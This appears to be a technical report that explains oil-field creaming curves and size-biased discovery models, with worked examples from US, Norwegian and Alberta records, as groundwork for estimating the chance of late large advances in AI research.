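# Oil-field creaming curves and the chance of late large advances in AI

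## What a creaming curve shows and why it bears on AI research

A creaming curve is a graph that petroleum geologists use to judge how far the search for oil and gas in a region has gone. The horizontal axis counts exploratory wells in the order they were drilled (some versions use dates instead), and the vertical axis shows the total volume of oil and gas found so far. In most regions the line climbs steeply at first, because early wells find the largest accumulations, and then flattens as later finds shrink. The name compares the early finds to cream, which is skimmed off milk first. Statisticians use probability models of this pattern to estimate how much oil remains and whether any very large accumulations are left. If researchers find ideas in AI the way companies find oil, big advances should become rarer as the subject ages.

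### Reading a curve from left to right

Drew, Grender and Turner (1983), in *Atlas of Discovery Rate Profiles*, plotted the drilling history of 35 geological provinces for the US Geological Survey. On the Chautauqua platform in Oklahoma, companies had drilled fewer than 2,000 exploratory wells by 1930 and had found over 7 billion barrels of oil equivalent, a unit that counts gas as the amount of oil with the same energy. That was about 85 percent of everything found in the province by 1975, and it appears on the graph as a steep climb at the left edge. Between 1930 and 1975 companies drilled another 11,500 wells but added only about 1 billion barrels, so the rest of the curve is long and nearly flat.

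The slope at any point is the volume found per well. Dividing the rounded figures gives at least 3.5 million barrels per well before 1930 and about 87,000 afterwards, a roughly fortyfold fall. Companies kept drilling anyway. Drew and colleagues explain that companies explore as long as they keep finding fields large enough to be profitable, however little those fields add to the total.

A curve can also steepen again. In the Gulf of Mexico this happened at about 3,000 wells, in the early 1970s, when drillers made major gas discoveries in a belt of geologically young rock. The yield rose from less than 2 million barrels per well to nearly 8 million between the 3,000th and the 3,500th well. The new finds totalled over 6 billion barrels, mostly in moderate to large fields. A single giant field instead produces one vertical step with ordinary slopes on either side. In the Norwegian North Sea,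 according to Norskpetroleum's *Exploration activity*, the largest steps came early, with Statfjord in 1974 and Troll in 1979. The curve then levelled off until Johan Sverdrup, the fifth-largest discovery ever on the Norwegian shelf, produced another step in 2010. Companies had been exploring that area since the mid-1960s.

A creaming curve shows a running total of finds, so it cannot fall, and it is easy to read too much into one that is still rising. GEO ExPro's *Norwegian Continental Shelf not yet creaming* reports a 2022 talk in which the consultant Anders Wittemann pointed to the continuing upward trend of the Norwegian curves. Norskpetroleum describes much the same record as levelling off. Both descriptions are accurate, but the slope is the useful evidence because it shows how much new finds are adding to the total.

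### The vocabulary of the search

A *field* is a separate accumulation of oil or gas. A *play* is a group of fields and drilling targets that share a geological origin and that companies search for in the same way. *A Probabilistic Model of Oil and Gas Discovery* (Kaufman, Balcer and Kruyt, 1975) describes how a play often begins with a geological insight, after which surveys identify *prospects*, which are undrilled places that may hold oil. A *wildcat well* is an exploratory well drilled to find a new field. Appraisal wells, which a company may drill to measure a field it has found, do not count as wildcats.

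A wildcat that finds no field is a *dry hole*. The label is partly economic. Kaufman and colleagues note that a well with a trace of oil, far too little to be profitable, may be recorded as dry. On the Norwegian shelf, 468 wildcats led to 229 discoveries between 2010 and 2024, so about half failed. Norskpetroleum calls this a high success rate by international standards.

In petroleum papers, including the one by Kaufman and colleagues, "pool" often means a single accumulation. In this report, "field" always means a single accumulation, and *pool* means the whole set of fields or ideas that can be found.

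How to read a creaming curve depends on whether it covers a single play or a region. Within one play, discoveries follow a fairly regular sequence. *Assessing Undiscovered Reserve Potential* (Cohn, Holzman and Cazier, 1988) compared 13 provinces and trends and found that large fields came first, then significant but smaller ones, then numerous small ones, whether the play lasted ten years or more than sixty. In the Illinois basin, for example, companies found most of the oil and gas before the 500th wildcat, but by 1975 they had drilled more than 16,000 exploratory wells.

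A regional curve adds several plays together, so it keeps climbing for as long as new plays open. World Oil's *Global deepwater creaming curve* shows this for discoveries worldwide in more than 400 metres of water. When the first large finds beneath the salt layers off Brazil were added to the record, the average over the whole history was just under 50 million barrels per well, compared with more than 100 million over the latest 100 wells. World Oil attributes the increasing size of finds to the steady arrival of new plays, first off Brazil and in the Gulf of Mexico, and later off West Africa and in the Asia-Pacific region.

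### Why the large ones come early

Suppose a cook pulls potatoes of very different sizes from a sack without looking. The cook will draw big ones more often because they take up more room, which statisticians call *size bias*. The cook also does not put potatoes back, so this is *sampling without replacement*. After a dozen draws most of the big potatoes are gone, and from then on the cook mostly draws small ones.

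Both conditions are necessary for the decline. If the cook returned each potato to the sack, large ones would keep turning up at the same rate. If every potato were equally likely to be drawn next, the early draws would be no bigger on average than the late ones. Even with both conditions, the decline holds only on average, so a large potato can stay in the sack until near the end.

Large oil fields tend to cover a wider area, so even a randomly placed well is more likely to hit one. This may explain much of the pattern. *Exploration history and random drilling models* describes a computer simulation in which the oil industry did no better than random drilling at finding giant fields. Companies also start with the areas that look best.

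In 1958 Arps and Roberts studied oil fields on the eastern flank of the Denver-Julesburg basin, in the western United States, and related the number of fields found in each size class to the number of wildcats drilled. Kaufman and colleagues turned the discovery process into an explicit probabilistic model in 1975. At the time, the highest published estimate of the oil still to be found in the United States was about 17 times the lowest, and they wanted a method with explicit assumptions that others could test. Oilmen had long observed that the larger fields in a play tend to be found first. In the model, this follows from the assumption that each remaining field's chance of being discovered next is proportional to its size. Kaufman and colleagues called their results promising but preliminary, and said that nobody should regard the model as empirically valid before further tests. In 1981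 Meisner and Demirmen, in *The creaming method*, named the decline the "creaming phenomenon" and offered a Bayesian way to forecast discoveries in mature regions, which starts from a prior estimate and revises it using drilling results.

### The question for AI research

In the comparison with AI, an advance, such as a new network design or training method, corresponds to an oil field, and the improvement it brings corresponds to the field's size. A research attempt corresponds to a wildcat well, and an attempt that leads nowhere corresponds to a dry hole. A *late large jump* is a single advance that comes after long search and is large compared with the advances before it. Such jumps should become rare as research matures if the possible advances form a fixed pool and researchers tend to find the largest ones first.

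The answer affects whether AI progress comes gradually or in leaps. If only modest ideas remain, each new system should improve a little on the one before, and developers and governments can use today's system to judge roughly what the next will be like. If a very large idea remains, one discovery could make a system far more capable than testers and lawmakers had prepared for.

Gradual progress can still be fast. The horizontal axis of a creaming curve is the number of wells drilled, not time, and companies can drill many wells in a year during a boom. If each well finds half as much oil as before but companies drill four times as many wells a year, annual discoveries double. Similarly, AI could advance quickly through many small discoveries, none large enough to count as a jump.

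Writers on science disagree about whether ideas get harder to find, as ore does in a mine. In *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, Holden Karnofsky defends the "innovation as mining" hypothesis, which holds that they naturally do in both art and science, so both should keep slowing down by default. *Science is mining not foraging* replies that research can get easier as well as harder, because it leaves behind tools and questions that earlier researchers did not have, just as digging exposes new rock. In oil-model terms, Karnofsky's hypothesis fits a *closed pool*, whose contents are fixed, while the reply describes an *open pool*, which gains new members as the search goes on. The deepwater curve shows how much this difference can matter, since a forecast based only on the first few plays would have missed the largest finds.

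### Smaller finds, dearer finds and an empty pool

When people say that a region or a science has matured, they may mean that its discoveries are getting smaller, that they cost more, or that little remains to be found. Each claim needs its own evidence because one can be true when another is false, as Norway shows.

Norwegian oil and gas discoveries have become smaller. According to state petroleum directorate figures reported by Hart Energy, a trade publisher, the average discovery in the country's portfolio fell from 20.8 million to 7.8 million cubic metres of oil equivalent after 1999. That comparison probably overstates the change, because the portfolio holds finds that still await development, and companies tend to develop the big ones first. But recent discoveries have also been small. The 21 made in 2025 totalled 67 million cubic metres, or about 3 million each.

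The trend in cost is less clear. *Exploration history and random drilling models* finds that the average drilling cost per barrel discovered rises constantly because the largest fields are found first. GEO ExPro's figures fit this, since companies in Norway's mature areas have needed more wells to find the same volume than in the less explored ones. Yet Norwegian exploration has returned four kroner for every krone spent over the past 25 years, according to energy-pedia's *Production outpaces resource growth on the NCS* (2026), which reprints an announcement by the directorate. Whether a small find is profitable depends on price and nearby infrastructure, so exploration can remain a good investment even as the cost per barrel rises. The cost of searching can also fall as finds get smaller. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* makes a similar point about research, where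 ideas get harder to find while people get better at finding them, and the rate of growth depends on the balance.

By official estimates, Norway is far from exhausting its petroleum. About 7 billion cubic metres of oil equivalent remain on the shelf, and around half of that is undiscovered. At the recent discovery rate of about 50 million cubic metres a year, companies would need some 70 years to find the undiscovered half. Norskpetroleum places 61 percent of the undiscovered volume in the Barents Sea, where companies have drilled 144 wildcats, compared with 859 in the North Sea. The estimate is uncertain because it relies so heavily on the least drilled area, and GEO ExPro gives a range of 6 to 30 billion barrels for the undiscovered volume.

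A large remaining total may also include no giant fields. Drew and colleagues concluded that few fields above 100 million barrels were left in the Permian and Gulf Coast basins of the United States, even if new plays opened. Across the provinces in their atlas, drillers had kept finding small fields at a nearly constant rate, which implied that many more small ones remained. For AI, the chance of a late large jump depends on the largest ideas still to be found, and a long supply of modest ones would leave that chance low.

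The best-known evidence on whether ideas get harder to find comes from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. As Karnofsky summarises in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, they found that the number of researchers has grown exponentially while various measures of research progress have not. A given rate of progress therefore takes more and more effort. This finding doesn't establish whether individual advances have become smaller, and it gives little evidence about whether a very large one remains.

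No published work appears to have fitted an oil-discovery model to advances in AI, so a number for the chance of a late large jump can only be an illustration. Getting to one takes these steps:

1. State the probability model that makes large fields tend to come first.
2. Turn a drilling record into a curve, with rules for what counts as a find, how large it is and when it happened.
3. Estimate from the record how much is left and how likely it is that a giant remains.
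4. Test such forecasts against regions where a giant turned up late.
5. Check whether research ideas meet the model's assumptions, above all the assumption of a fixed pool.
6. Assemble a record of AI advances with a size for each.
7. Calculate the chance of a late large jump, and see how much it changes when the assumptions change.

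## Why the largest fields tend to be found first

Kaufman, Balcer and Kruyt's 1975 model describes a single play in two stages. Fields of various sizes first form in the ground, and explorers then find them one after another. The model makes one assumption about each stage. Together, these give a probability for every possible order of discovery, which determines how likely it is that a giant field remains after a long search.

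### The two assumptions

Kaufman and colleagues' first assumption was that the sizes of the N fields in a play are independent draws from one *lognormal* distribution, which means that the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. Most fields are then small and a few are enormous. In the distribution they used for their simulations, the median field held about 403,000 barrels, but the average was 1.8 million because the few largest fields raise it.

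The lognormal shape had some support. When Arps and Roberts plotted their Denver-Julesburg fields on graph paper for this distribution, the points fell very close to a straight line, even for the largest fields. But Kaufman (1992), in *Statistical Issues in the Assessment of Undiscovered Oil and Gas Resources*, found no convincing geological explanation for it. Of the plays he reviewed, Lloydminster in western Canada came closest to being fully explored, with more than 2,500 deposits found. The lognormal curve fitted all but the very largest and the very smallest of them. The misfit among the largest deposits is a problem because the chance of finding a giant field late depends on how many very large fields there are.

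The second assumption is that explorers draw fields without replacement, as with the potatoes, and that each remaining field's chance of being found next is proportional to its size. A field that holds a tenth of the undiscovered oil therefore has a one-in-ten chance of being found next. Statisticians call this *successive sampling*.

Uppuluri and Patil's *Sampling Proportional to Random Size* describes the model as having two random stages. The pool is a random sample from a larger, imaginary population, and the discoveries are a sample from the pool. The first stage lets the model assign a probability to a field larger than any found so far.

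Both assumptions apply within a single play. Kaufman and colleagues reasoned that a rise in the oil price may make companies drill a play faster, but does not change which fields they are likely to find next. The model therefore measures progress by the number of discoveries instead of by time. They called the claim about prices "patently false" for a mixture of plays, because a higher price may push companies towards riskier plays with larger fields.

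### The probability of an order

Suppose a play contains three fields, of 1,500, 450 and 100 million barrels. *Predicting the Time Rate of Supply from a Petroleum Play* (Kaufman, Runggaldier and Livne, 1979) used these sizes to represent the fields of a North Sea play. If each field's chance of being found next is proportional to its size, the largest field comes first with probability 1,500/2,050, or 73 percent. The medium field then comes second with probability 450/550, or 82 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 60 percent chance that explorers find the fields in order from largest to smallest.

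The general formula works the same way. Label the sizes A_1, A_2 and so on up to A_N, in the order of discovery. The probability of that order is

A_1/(A_1 + … + A_N) × A_2/(A_2 + … + A_N) × … × A_N/A_N

Each factor stands for one discovery, and the factor for discovery number j is A_j/(A_j + … + A_N). The numerator is the size of the field discovered, and the denominator is the total size of all fields still undiscovered just before the find, including that one. The denominator shrinks from one factor to the next because each discovered field is removed from the total. The last factor is always 1 because only one field remains.

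The probability of just the first few discoveries is the product of the factors for those discoveries. The denominators still include the sizes of undiscovered fields, which are unknown, so fitting the model to a real record requires special methods.

By the formula, the chance that explorers in the three-field play find the smallest field first, then the medium one, then the largest is about 1.1 percent. The largest field also comes last in one other order, and the two orders together have a probability of 2.5 percent. So in a tiny pool with strong size bias, the largest field can still be found last, but it rarely is. For larger pools, *Size-biased permutation of a finite sequence with independent and identically distributed terms* (Pitman and Tran, 2012) relates the last few draws to the few smallest items in the pool.

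### How strongly size matters

Strict proportionality is a strong claim. It requires a field of 1,000 million barrels to be exactly ten times as likely to come next as a field of 100 million. In 1979 Bloomfield and four co-authors suggested a simple way to relax it, which Kaufman describes in his review. They raised every size in the second assumption to a power β, so that the chance of discovery is proportional to size^β instead of size. The factor for discovery number j becomes

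A_j^β/(A_j^β + … + A_N^β)

This power, β, is called the *discoverability exponent*. When β is 1, the formula is the same as the original. When β is 0, every field has a weight of 1, so all orders of discovery are equally likely. As β grows without limit, the largest remaining field takes almost all the weight at each step, and the order of discovery approaches largest to smallest.

In the three-field play, the chance that explorers find the fields in order from largest to smallest rises quickly as β increases. It is 17 percent when β is 0, 38 percent when β is 0.5, 60 percent when β is 1, 87 percent when β is 2 and more than 99 percent when β is 5.

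The value of β depends on what "size" means. Arps and Roberts measured fields by area, which Kaufman considers natural in the Denver-Julesburg basin, where most fields lie in traps that seismic surveys do not easily identify. In other geological settings, another attribute may control how easy a field is to find. Even where area controls this, β will be different if size means volume. If all fields had the same shape, volume would grow with the cube of their width and area with the square, so area would be proportional to volume^(2/3). Random drilling would then give a β of about 0.67 for volume.

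Petroleum papers use "random" in two ways. Random *drilling* means that each patch of ground is equally likely to get a well, which still favours large fields. Random *sampling* means that each field is equally likely to be found next, whatever its size, so β is 0. Drew, Attanasi and Schuenemeyer (1988), in *Observed oil and gas field size distributions*, state that empirical evidence "strongly suggests" that explorers find larger fields earlier than random sampling would, which corresponds to a β above 0. Their statement doesn't show that β is as high as 1, and the chance of a late giant depends heavily on whether β is 0.5 or 1.

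### A waiting time for every field

The product formula is awkward for working out what remains after a long search, because each factor depends on all the earlier discoveries. An equivalent description treats each field separately.

Kaufman credits the statistician Louis Gordon with comparing successive sampling to a game of darts. Each field covers a patch of the board in proportion to its size, and the darts land at random. A dart that lands on bare board, or on a patch that has already been hit, finds nothing new. Each remaining patch's chance of being hit next is therefore proportional to its area, as the second assumption requires, so larger fields tend to be found earlier.

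If the darts arrive at a steady average rate, the time until a patch's first dart is random and tends to be shorter for larger patches. Gordon (1983), in *Successive Sampling in Large Finite Populations*, linked the order of selection under successive sampling to waiting times of this kind. Each field has an independent *exponential* waiting time, meaning that the chance of the wait ending at any moment doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. The fields are discovered in order of their waiting times, shortest first.

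With a discoverability exponent β, a field of size s has an exponential waiting time with rate s^β, which is the chance of discovery per small unit of effort. The chance that a given field is the next discovery is its rate divided by the sum of the rates of all the undiscovered fields, as in the product formula. The same rule applies after each find because exponential waiting times are memoryless, meaning that the effort already spent doesn't affect how much more is needed to find the remaining fields.

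The chance that a field escapes discovery follows in a few steps. Let t be the total search effort, and divide it into n small equal steps. In each step the field has a chance of about s^β t/n of being the driller's next success, so it escapes that step with probability 1 − s^β t/n. It escapes all n steps with probability (1 − s^β t/n)^n. As the steps get smaller, this approaches

exp(−s^β t)

where exp(−y) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −y. Effort here is an abstract quantity, not a number of years or wells. Its unit is the amount of search in which a field of size 1 has, on average, one discovery's worth of chance.

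To find how many large fields remain, take the number that nature supplied at each size and multiply by the chance that a field of that size has escaped. If f(s) is the probability density of field sizes, the expected number of undiscovered fields larger than x is

N × ∫ f(s) exp(−s^β t) ds, with s running from x upward

The term N f(s) ds is the expected number of fields with sizes close to s at the start of exploration. The exponential term is the share of those fields that explorers have missed, and the integral adds up the expected number of missed fields over all sizes above x. When this total is much smaller than 1, it is also close to the probability that at least one field larger than x remains to be found.

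### Why search thins even a heavy tail

A lognormal distribution has many more very large fields than a bell curve, but some distributions have still more. Kaufman and colleagues mention the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's argument for a family of distributions with tails so heavy that the average size may not exist. With such a distribution, it might seem that another giant field always remains to be found.

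The exponential term prevents this if β is above 0 and the pool is closed. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 fields, all are larger than size 1, about 100 are larger than size 10 and about 10 are larger than size 100, so a tenfold increase in size makes fields ten times rarer. If β is 1 and the search effort is 0.05, explorers find 172 fields on average. A field of size 10 then has a 61 percent chance of remaining undiscovered, compared with 0.7 percent for a field of size 100 and a negligible chance for one of size 1,000. The expected number of undiscovered fields above size 100 drops from 10 to 0.01.

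The tail thins because, as size rises, the chance that a field stays undiscovered eventually falls faster than the number of fields. In this pool, the number of fields falls tenfold each time size rises tenfold. The chance of staying undiscovered falls exponentially, and for any positive β an exponential term eventually falls faster than any fixed power of size.

A closed pool that starts with many giants can keep some of them through a long search if size has only a weak effect on discovery. If β is 0.5 and explorers again find 172 fields on average, about 2.1 fields above size 100 remain, compared with 0.01 before. If β is 0, about 8.3 remain, because the search removes the same share of fields of every size.

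### A play with one giant

A smaller invented play makes the effect of β easier to follow. It has 111 fields: one giant of size 100, ten medium fields of size 10 and a hundred small fields of size 1. Each of the three groups holds a total of 100, so the play holds 300 and the average field size is 2.7.

If β is 1, the giant has one-third of the total weight, so it is the first discovery one time in three. The first find has an average size of 37, because sizes of 100, 10 and 1 are equally likely. That is almost 14 times the average field size in the play.

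Under the waiting-time formula, once the search effort reaches 0.05125, the giant has a 99.4 percent chance of having been found, each medium field a 40 percent chance and each small field a 5 percent chance. On average, explorers have found 10 fields by then, consisting of 0.99 giants, 4.0 medium fields and 5.0 small ones.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β. In each row, the last column uses whatever effort gives 10 discoveries on average.

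| β | Chance that the first find is the giant | Average size of the first find | Chance that the giant remains after about 10 finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 2.7 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 10 | 47% |
| 1 | 33% | 37 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 90% | 91 | practically 0 |

The tendency to find the largest fields first is therefore stronger when β is higher. When β is 0.5, the first field found is still nearly four times the average size, but the giant has almost a 50 percent chance of being undiscovered after 10 finds. The chance that the giant remains undiscovered falls to 10 percent after about 5 finds if β is 1, about 27 if β is 0.5 and about 100 if β is 0.

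An undiscovered giant does not become harder to find as exploration continues. Suppose β is 1 and the giant is still undiscovered after an effort of 0.05125. By then explorers have found about four of the medium fields, so the giant makes up a larger share of what remains, and its chance of being the next discovery has risen from 33 percent to roughly 39 percent. A long run of small finds is therefore strong evidence against a remaining giant if β is 1, but weak evidence if β is close to 0.

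The sizes of the fields already found are also a poor guide to the sizes of those that remain. With β at 1, the first 10 or so discoveries in this play average about 14 in size, and the remaining fields average about 1.5. Anyone who treated the early discoveries as typical would overestimate the remaining volume almost tenfold.

### The discovery decline curve

Kaufman's *discovery decline curve* plots the expected size of each find against its order of discovery. Unlike a creaming curve, it shows the finds one by one and leaves out dry wells. In the play with three fields and a β of 1, the first find averages 1,201 million barrels, the second 654 million and the third 195 million.

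To account for dry wells, Kaufman and colleagues proposed a third assumption, that the chance of a well finding any field depends on the volume of the undiscovered fields relative to the volume of the undrilled prospects. The success rate should then fall on average as a play gets older, although they acknowledged that in some plays it keeps rising for a while. They also said that nobody had validated this assumption empirically. The assumption is at least consistent with *Exploration history and random drilling models*, which reports that success per unit of search effort in the United States had declined exponentially since 1929.

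The decline curve has no simple formula for realistic numbers of fields, so Kaufman and colleagues simulated it. They generated pools of 100, 150, 300, 600 and 1,200 fields, drew fields from each pool with probability proportional to size, and averaged the results of 1,000 runs. The first find was on average more than 12 times the mean of the distribution that supplied the fields in the pools of 100, and more than 17 times that mean in the pools of 1,200. Average sizes then fell steeply, and in the pools of 100 only the first 20 finds had average sizes above that mean.

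The steepness of the curve depends on how unequal the fields are in size. When β is 1, the expected size of the first find in a known pool is the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Squaring gives the largest fields much more influence. Uppuluri and Patil derived exact results for the gamma family of distributions, many of which are less extreme than the lognormal. For the exponential distribution, a member of that family, the first find is on average slightly less than twice the mean field size. The 1975 simulations used a lognormal distribution with a log variance of 3, which is a measure of how widely the sizes spread. Kaufman, Runggaldier and Livne obtained a value of 6.38 from ten North Sea discoveries, which would mean far more inequality, but ten discoveries is a small sample.

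The simulations also showed that the expected size of a find depends on what share of the pool's fields explorers have already found. Kaufman and colleagues plotted average find size against the ratio of discovered to undiscovered fields, and the curves for all five pool sizes were almost indistinguishable. The 20th find from a pool of 100 thus has nearly the same expected size as the 240th from a pool of 1,200. Explorers therefore can't tell how far a search has progressed from the number of discoveries alone.

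Later work replaced much of the simulation with formulas. *Oil and gas discovery modelled as sampling proportional to random size* (Barouch and Kaufman, 1976) developed the theory further, and Kaufman credits Barouch and himself with an exact integral for the decline curve that holds for any size distribution with a finite average. *A probabilistic model of petroleum discovery* (Fuller and Wang, 1993) gave compact formulas for calculations that had needed lengthy simulations.

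Simulation is still the easiest way to see the model at work, and the waiting times make it simple. Tarach (2023), in *Supplementary Derivations for Section 3*, describes a method that a spreadsheet can handle:

1. Draw a size for each field from the chosen distribution.
2. Draw a random number for each field from an exponential distribution with an average of 1.
3. Divide that number by the field's size^β to get its waiting time.
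4. Sort the fields from the shortest waiting time to the longest, which gives the order of discovery.

Repeating this many times and averaging the first finds, the second finds and so on produces the decline curve.

### The comparison with Alberta

Kaufman and colleagues compared their simulations with fields from the Canadian province of Alberta. They first tested whether the recorded field sizes in each of 21 categories fit a lognormal or a gamma distribution better. At the 5 percent significance level, they rejected the gamma distribution and accepted the lognormal in 15 categories. They accepted both in four categories, which had samples of only 16 to 29 fields, and rejected both in the other two.

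They then plotted several of the samples on lognormal graph paper. If the sizes are independent lognormal draws, each plot should be close to a straight line, including at the ends. On average, the Alberta samples had much fatter upper tails, with more very large fields than such draws should produce.

The model predicts this pattern because explorers who find large fields first collect a sample that contains a larger share of them than the pool does, even when field sizes in the pool are perfectly lognormal. In the simulations, the sizes of the discovered fields plotted close to a straight line in the middle and had a fat upper tail. The undiscovered fields had a thin upper tail, which grew thinner as explorers found more of the pool.

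The match supports the model but does not test its central claim. The plots would look similar if explorers had drawn fields without regard to size from a pool with a fatter-than-lognormal tail. Mixing fields of different geological types can also distort the tails, as McCrossan's earlier study of western Canada had shown. The plots also don't show the order of discovery, so shuffling the discovery dates within each category would leave them unchanged, even though the largest fields might no longer come first.

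Even when a record does show finds shrinking in order, the decline can have another explanation. Meisner and Demirmen's 1981 model also produces shrinking finds, but Kaufman explains that it treats the pool as infinite and lets β fall steadily as companies drill more wells. In this model, finds get smaller because explorers gradually lose their ability to pick out large fields, while the supply of large fields never runs down.

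The two mechanisms can produce similar decline curves but very different chances of finding a giant late in the search. Suppose explorers drew from an endless supply of fields in the same proportions as the 111-field play, while β fell from 1 to 0. The average size of a find would fall from 37 to 2.7. Once β reached 0, one discovery in 111 would still be a giant on average, however long the search went on. In the closed play with β fixed at 1, the chance that the giant is still undiscovered after 100 finds is practically zero.

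## Building the curve from a drilling record

Before plotting a creaming curve, an analyst has to decide which wells to include and how to measure field size and exploration effort. Each choice can create an apparent decline that the geology doesn't explain, or hide a real one.

### From a list of wells to a curve

The wells should all belong to one play. A play usually lies within one rock formation, but some in California and the Rocky Mountains span several. Kaufman notes that geologists broadly agree on what a play is but often disagree about where a particular one ends. A wrong boundary can put wells from two or more plays in the same record. According to Kaufman, Adelman and colleagues showed in 1983 that such mixing can drastically bias an estimate of the discoverability exponent β.

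Even a well-drawn boundary does not guarantee a usable curve. Sorrell and Speirs (2009) write in *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources* that extrapolating from past discoveries works only if the region is geologically uniform, companies have been fairly free to explore it, and depletion outweighs improvements in technology. They add that regions often don't meet these conditions.

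The analyst then lists the exploratory wells in the order they were drilled, including the dry holes, and assigns each field to the well that found it. Suppose the first six wells in a play find 0, 60, 0, 90, 0 and 10 million barrels. The analyst plots the running total for each well, which is 0, 60, 60, 150, 150 and 160 million barrels. The curve rises at each find and stays flat at each dry hole.

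Real lists of discoveries are incomplete. Companies may not report fields too small to be profitable, which barely affects the total volume but makes small fields look scarcer than they are. Recent finds may also be missing. When Drew, Grender and Turner plotted separate curves for each size of field in their 1983 atlas, many of the curves ended in a flat stretch, as if explorers had stopped finding new fields. They told readers to disregard it because the database did not yet include all the latest discoveries.

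### Area or volume

Most creaming curves measure fields by recoverable volume, because that is what companies can sell. Area may better predict which field will be found next, and it can be far from proportional to volume. *Petroleum-Resource Appraisal and Discovery Rate Forecasting in Partially Explored Regions* (Drew, Schuenemeyer and colleagues, 1980) reports that Denver basin fields of about 2 to 4 million barrels covered an average of 1.09 square miles, while fields with one-eighth as much oil covered 0.34 square miles, about a third of the area.

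An analyst can use both measures, with area to model the order of discovery and volume to add up what explorers have found.

### Reserve growth

Kaufman notes that companies know the size of a field precisely only late in its producing life. The first estimate relies on a few wells, and further drilling and better recovery methods often raise it. This upward revision is called *reserve growth*.

Analysts usually backdate the revisions. If a company found a field in 1950 and added to its estimated size in 1995, they credit the extra barrels to 1950, so that the curve shows when the oil was found rather than when the estimate changed. But backdating favours old fields. A field from 1950 has had decades of upward revisions, while one found last year has had none, so recent finds look smaller than they will prove to be.

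For example, suppose every field ends up twice as large as its first estimate. Measured by final size, early wells in a region found 100 million barrels each and recent wells found 50 million. The early fields have finished growing, but the recent ones are still listed at their first estimates, so the record shows a fourfold decline, from 100 million barrels per well to 25 million, when the actual decline was twofold.

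The usual correction is a *growth function*, which multiplies each field's current estimate by a factor that depends on the field's age. In this example the factor for a new field is 2, which restores the 50 million. In the US Geological Survey's *New Millennium World Petroleum Assessment Data Form for Conventional Assessment Units* (1999), the geologist assessing Australia's Gippsland basin applied a growth function from the Minerals Management Service, the agency then responsible for American offshore estimates. The form also gives the minimum field size in "grown" barrels, which include the expected revisions.

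Using a growth function means assuming that new fields will grow as old ones did, and too large a factor would hide a real decline. Leaving out the correction is the more familiar mistake. Sorrell and Speirs find that analysts who fit curves to discovery data commonly do this, and that it has probably contributed to underestimates of how much oil there is. Omitting the correction can also hide a late giant. A field first recorded at 60 million barrels that later doubled would pass the 1983 atlas's threshold of 100 million barrels for a giant, but the first record would not show this.

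### Wells, feet, years or ground covered

The simplest measure of effort is the number of exploratory wells. A deep well costs more than a shallow one, so some analysts prefer the total depth drilled. The choice seems to matter little. Drew, Grender and Turner plotted discovery rates both ways and found that in most provinces the two graphs had the same general form and much of the same detail. They concluded that either measure would produce the same forecasts.

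Using years has a larger effect. If companies stop drilling because the oil price has collapsed, a curve plotted against time flattens as though the fields had run out. The date is also a poor guide to a play's maturity, since Cohn and colleagues found that some plays age much faster than others. Still, someone planning gas supplies needs dates. A conventional creaming curve predicts how much explorers will eventually find but not how much they will find in the next 15 years, so *A simple and practical method for estimating undiscovered hydrocarbons* uses annual data.

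Counting wells treats every well as the same amount of search, although a well drilled close to an earlier dry hole reveals less than one drilled in untouched ground. Analysts can instead measure the area that the wells have ruled out.

### How much ground the wells have covered

The area method grew out of Arps and Roberts's 1958 work on the Denver-Julesburg basin. Jensen, in *A Comparison of Two Drilling Cost Models for Non-Associated Natural Gas*, gives their formula for the number of fields of one size that W wildcats will find:

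F_W = F_0 (1 − e^(−CaW/B))

Here F_0 is the number of such fields at the start, a is the area of each field, B is the area of the basin and C measures how much better the drilling is than random. Arps and Roberts set C to 2 for fields of every size when companies drill with geological information. In American records, wells sited on such information succeeded about 2.75 times as often as others, but Arps and Roberts chose a lower value because surveys in the 1950s could not detect many of the traps in this basin.

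Drew and colleagues replaced both judgements, the basin's boundary and the value of *C*, with estimates from the drilling record. They first worked out how much ground the wells had covered. Suppose drillers are looking for fields with an area of *a* square miles. A dry well shows that no such field lies beneath it, which rules out a patch of possible field centres of the same area. Where two wells' patches overlap, the later well adds less new ground.

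If the wells land at random in a region of area B and have already covered an area A, the next well adds a(1 − A/B) on average. Each well therefore leaves a share of 1 − a/B of the uncovered ground still uncovered. After n wells the uncovered share of the region is (1 − a/B)^n, which is close to e^(−na/B) when a is small compared with B. The area covered is

A(n) = B(1 − e^(−na/B))

The same wells rule out more ground for large fields than for small ones. By the end of 1952, wells in the Denver basin had ruled out an average of 1.71 square miles each for fields of 4.3 square miles. Two years later the average had dropped to 1.26, because the wells were getting crowded. For fields of 1.09 square miles, the average fell much less, from 0.545 to 0.478. Drew and colleagues point out that drillers may have searched all of a basin for large fields but only 10 percent of it for small ones.

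An analyst who knows where the wells are can also measure the ground they cover and solve the formula for B. If 1,000 wells that each cover one square mile together cover 900 square miles, B is about 4,700 square miles. If they overlap more and cover only 800, B is about 2,150. If they don't overlap at all, the estimate is infinite, because there is no evidence that the drillers have any limits.

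Drew and colleagues call this estimate the *effective basin area*, meaning the part of the basin where drillers are willing to drill. Many Denver basin wells were development wells, which companies drill to produce oil from a field they have already found. These wells were about a quarter of a mile apart and the areas they tested overlapped heavily, so the team counted each as a fraction of an exploratory well. The fraction was 0.54 for the smallest fields in their study and 0.16 for the largest.

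### Discovery efficiency

Drillers do not choose sites at random. Drew and colleagues measure their skill by the *discovery efficiency*, c, which is how many times as likely a small amount of the drillers' searching is to find a field as the same amount of random searching. They estimate c separately for each class of field size.

Under random search, the undiscovered fields are spread evenly over the unsearched ground. Searching 1 percent of that ground then finds 1 percent of the remaining fields on average. With an efficiency of c, it finds about c percent of them. Adding up many such small steps gives the fraction of the size class that drillers have found:

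f = 1 − (1 − A/B)^c

Drew and colleagues work through an example with 100 fields of one size in an effective basin of 10,000 square miles. Random search finds 10 fields in each 1,000 square miles. If c is 2.5, the first 1,000 square miles yields 100 × (1 − 0.9^2.5), or 23.2 fields, and each later 1,000 square miles yields fewer.

| Total area searched (square miles) | Finds in the latest 1,000 square miles, c = 1 | Finds in the latest 1,000 square miles, c = 2.5 |
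|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 23.2 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 19.6 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 8,000 | 10 | 3.1 |
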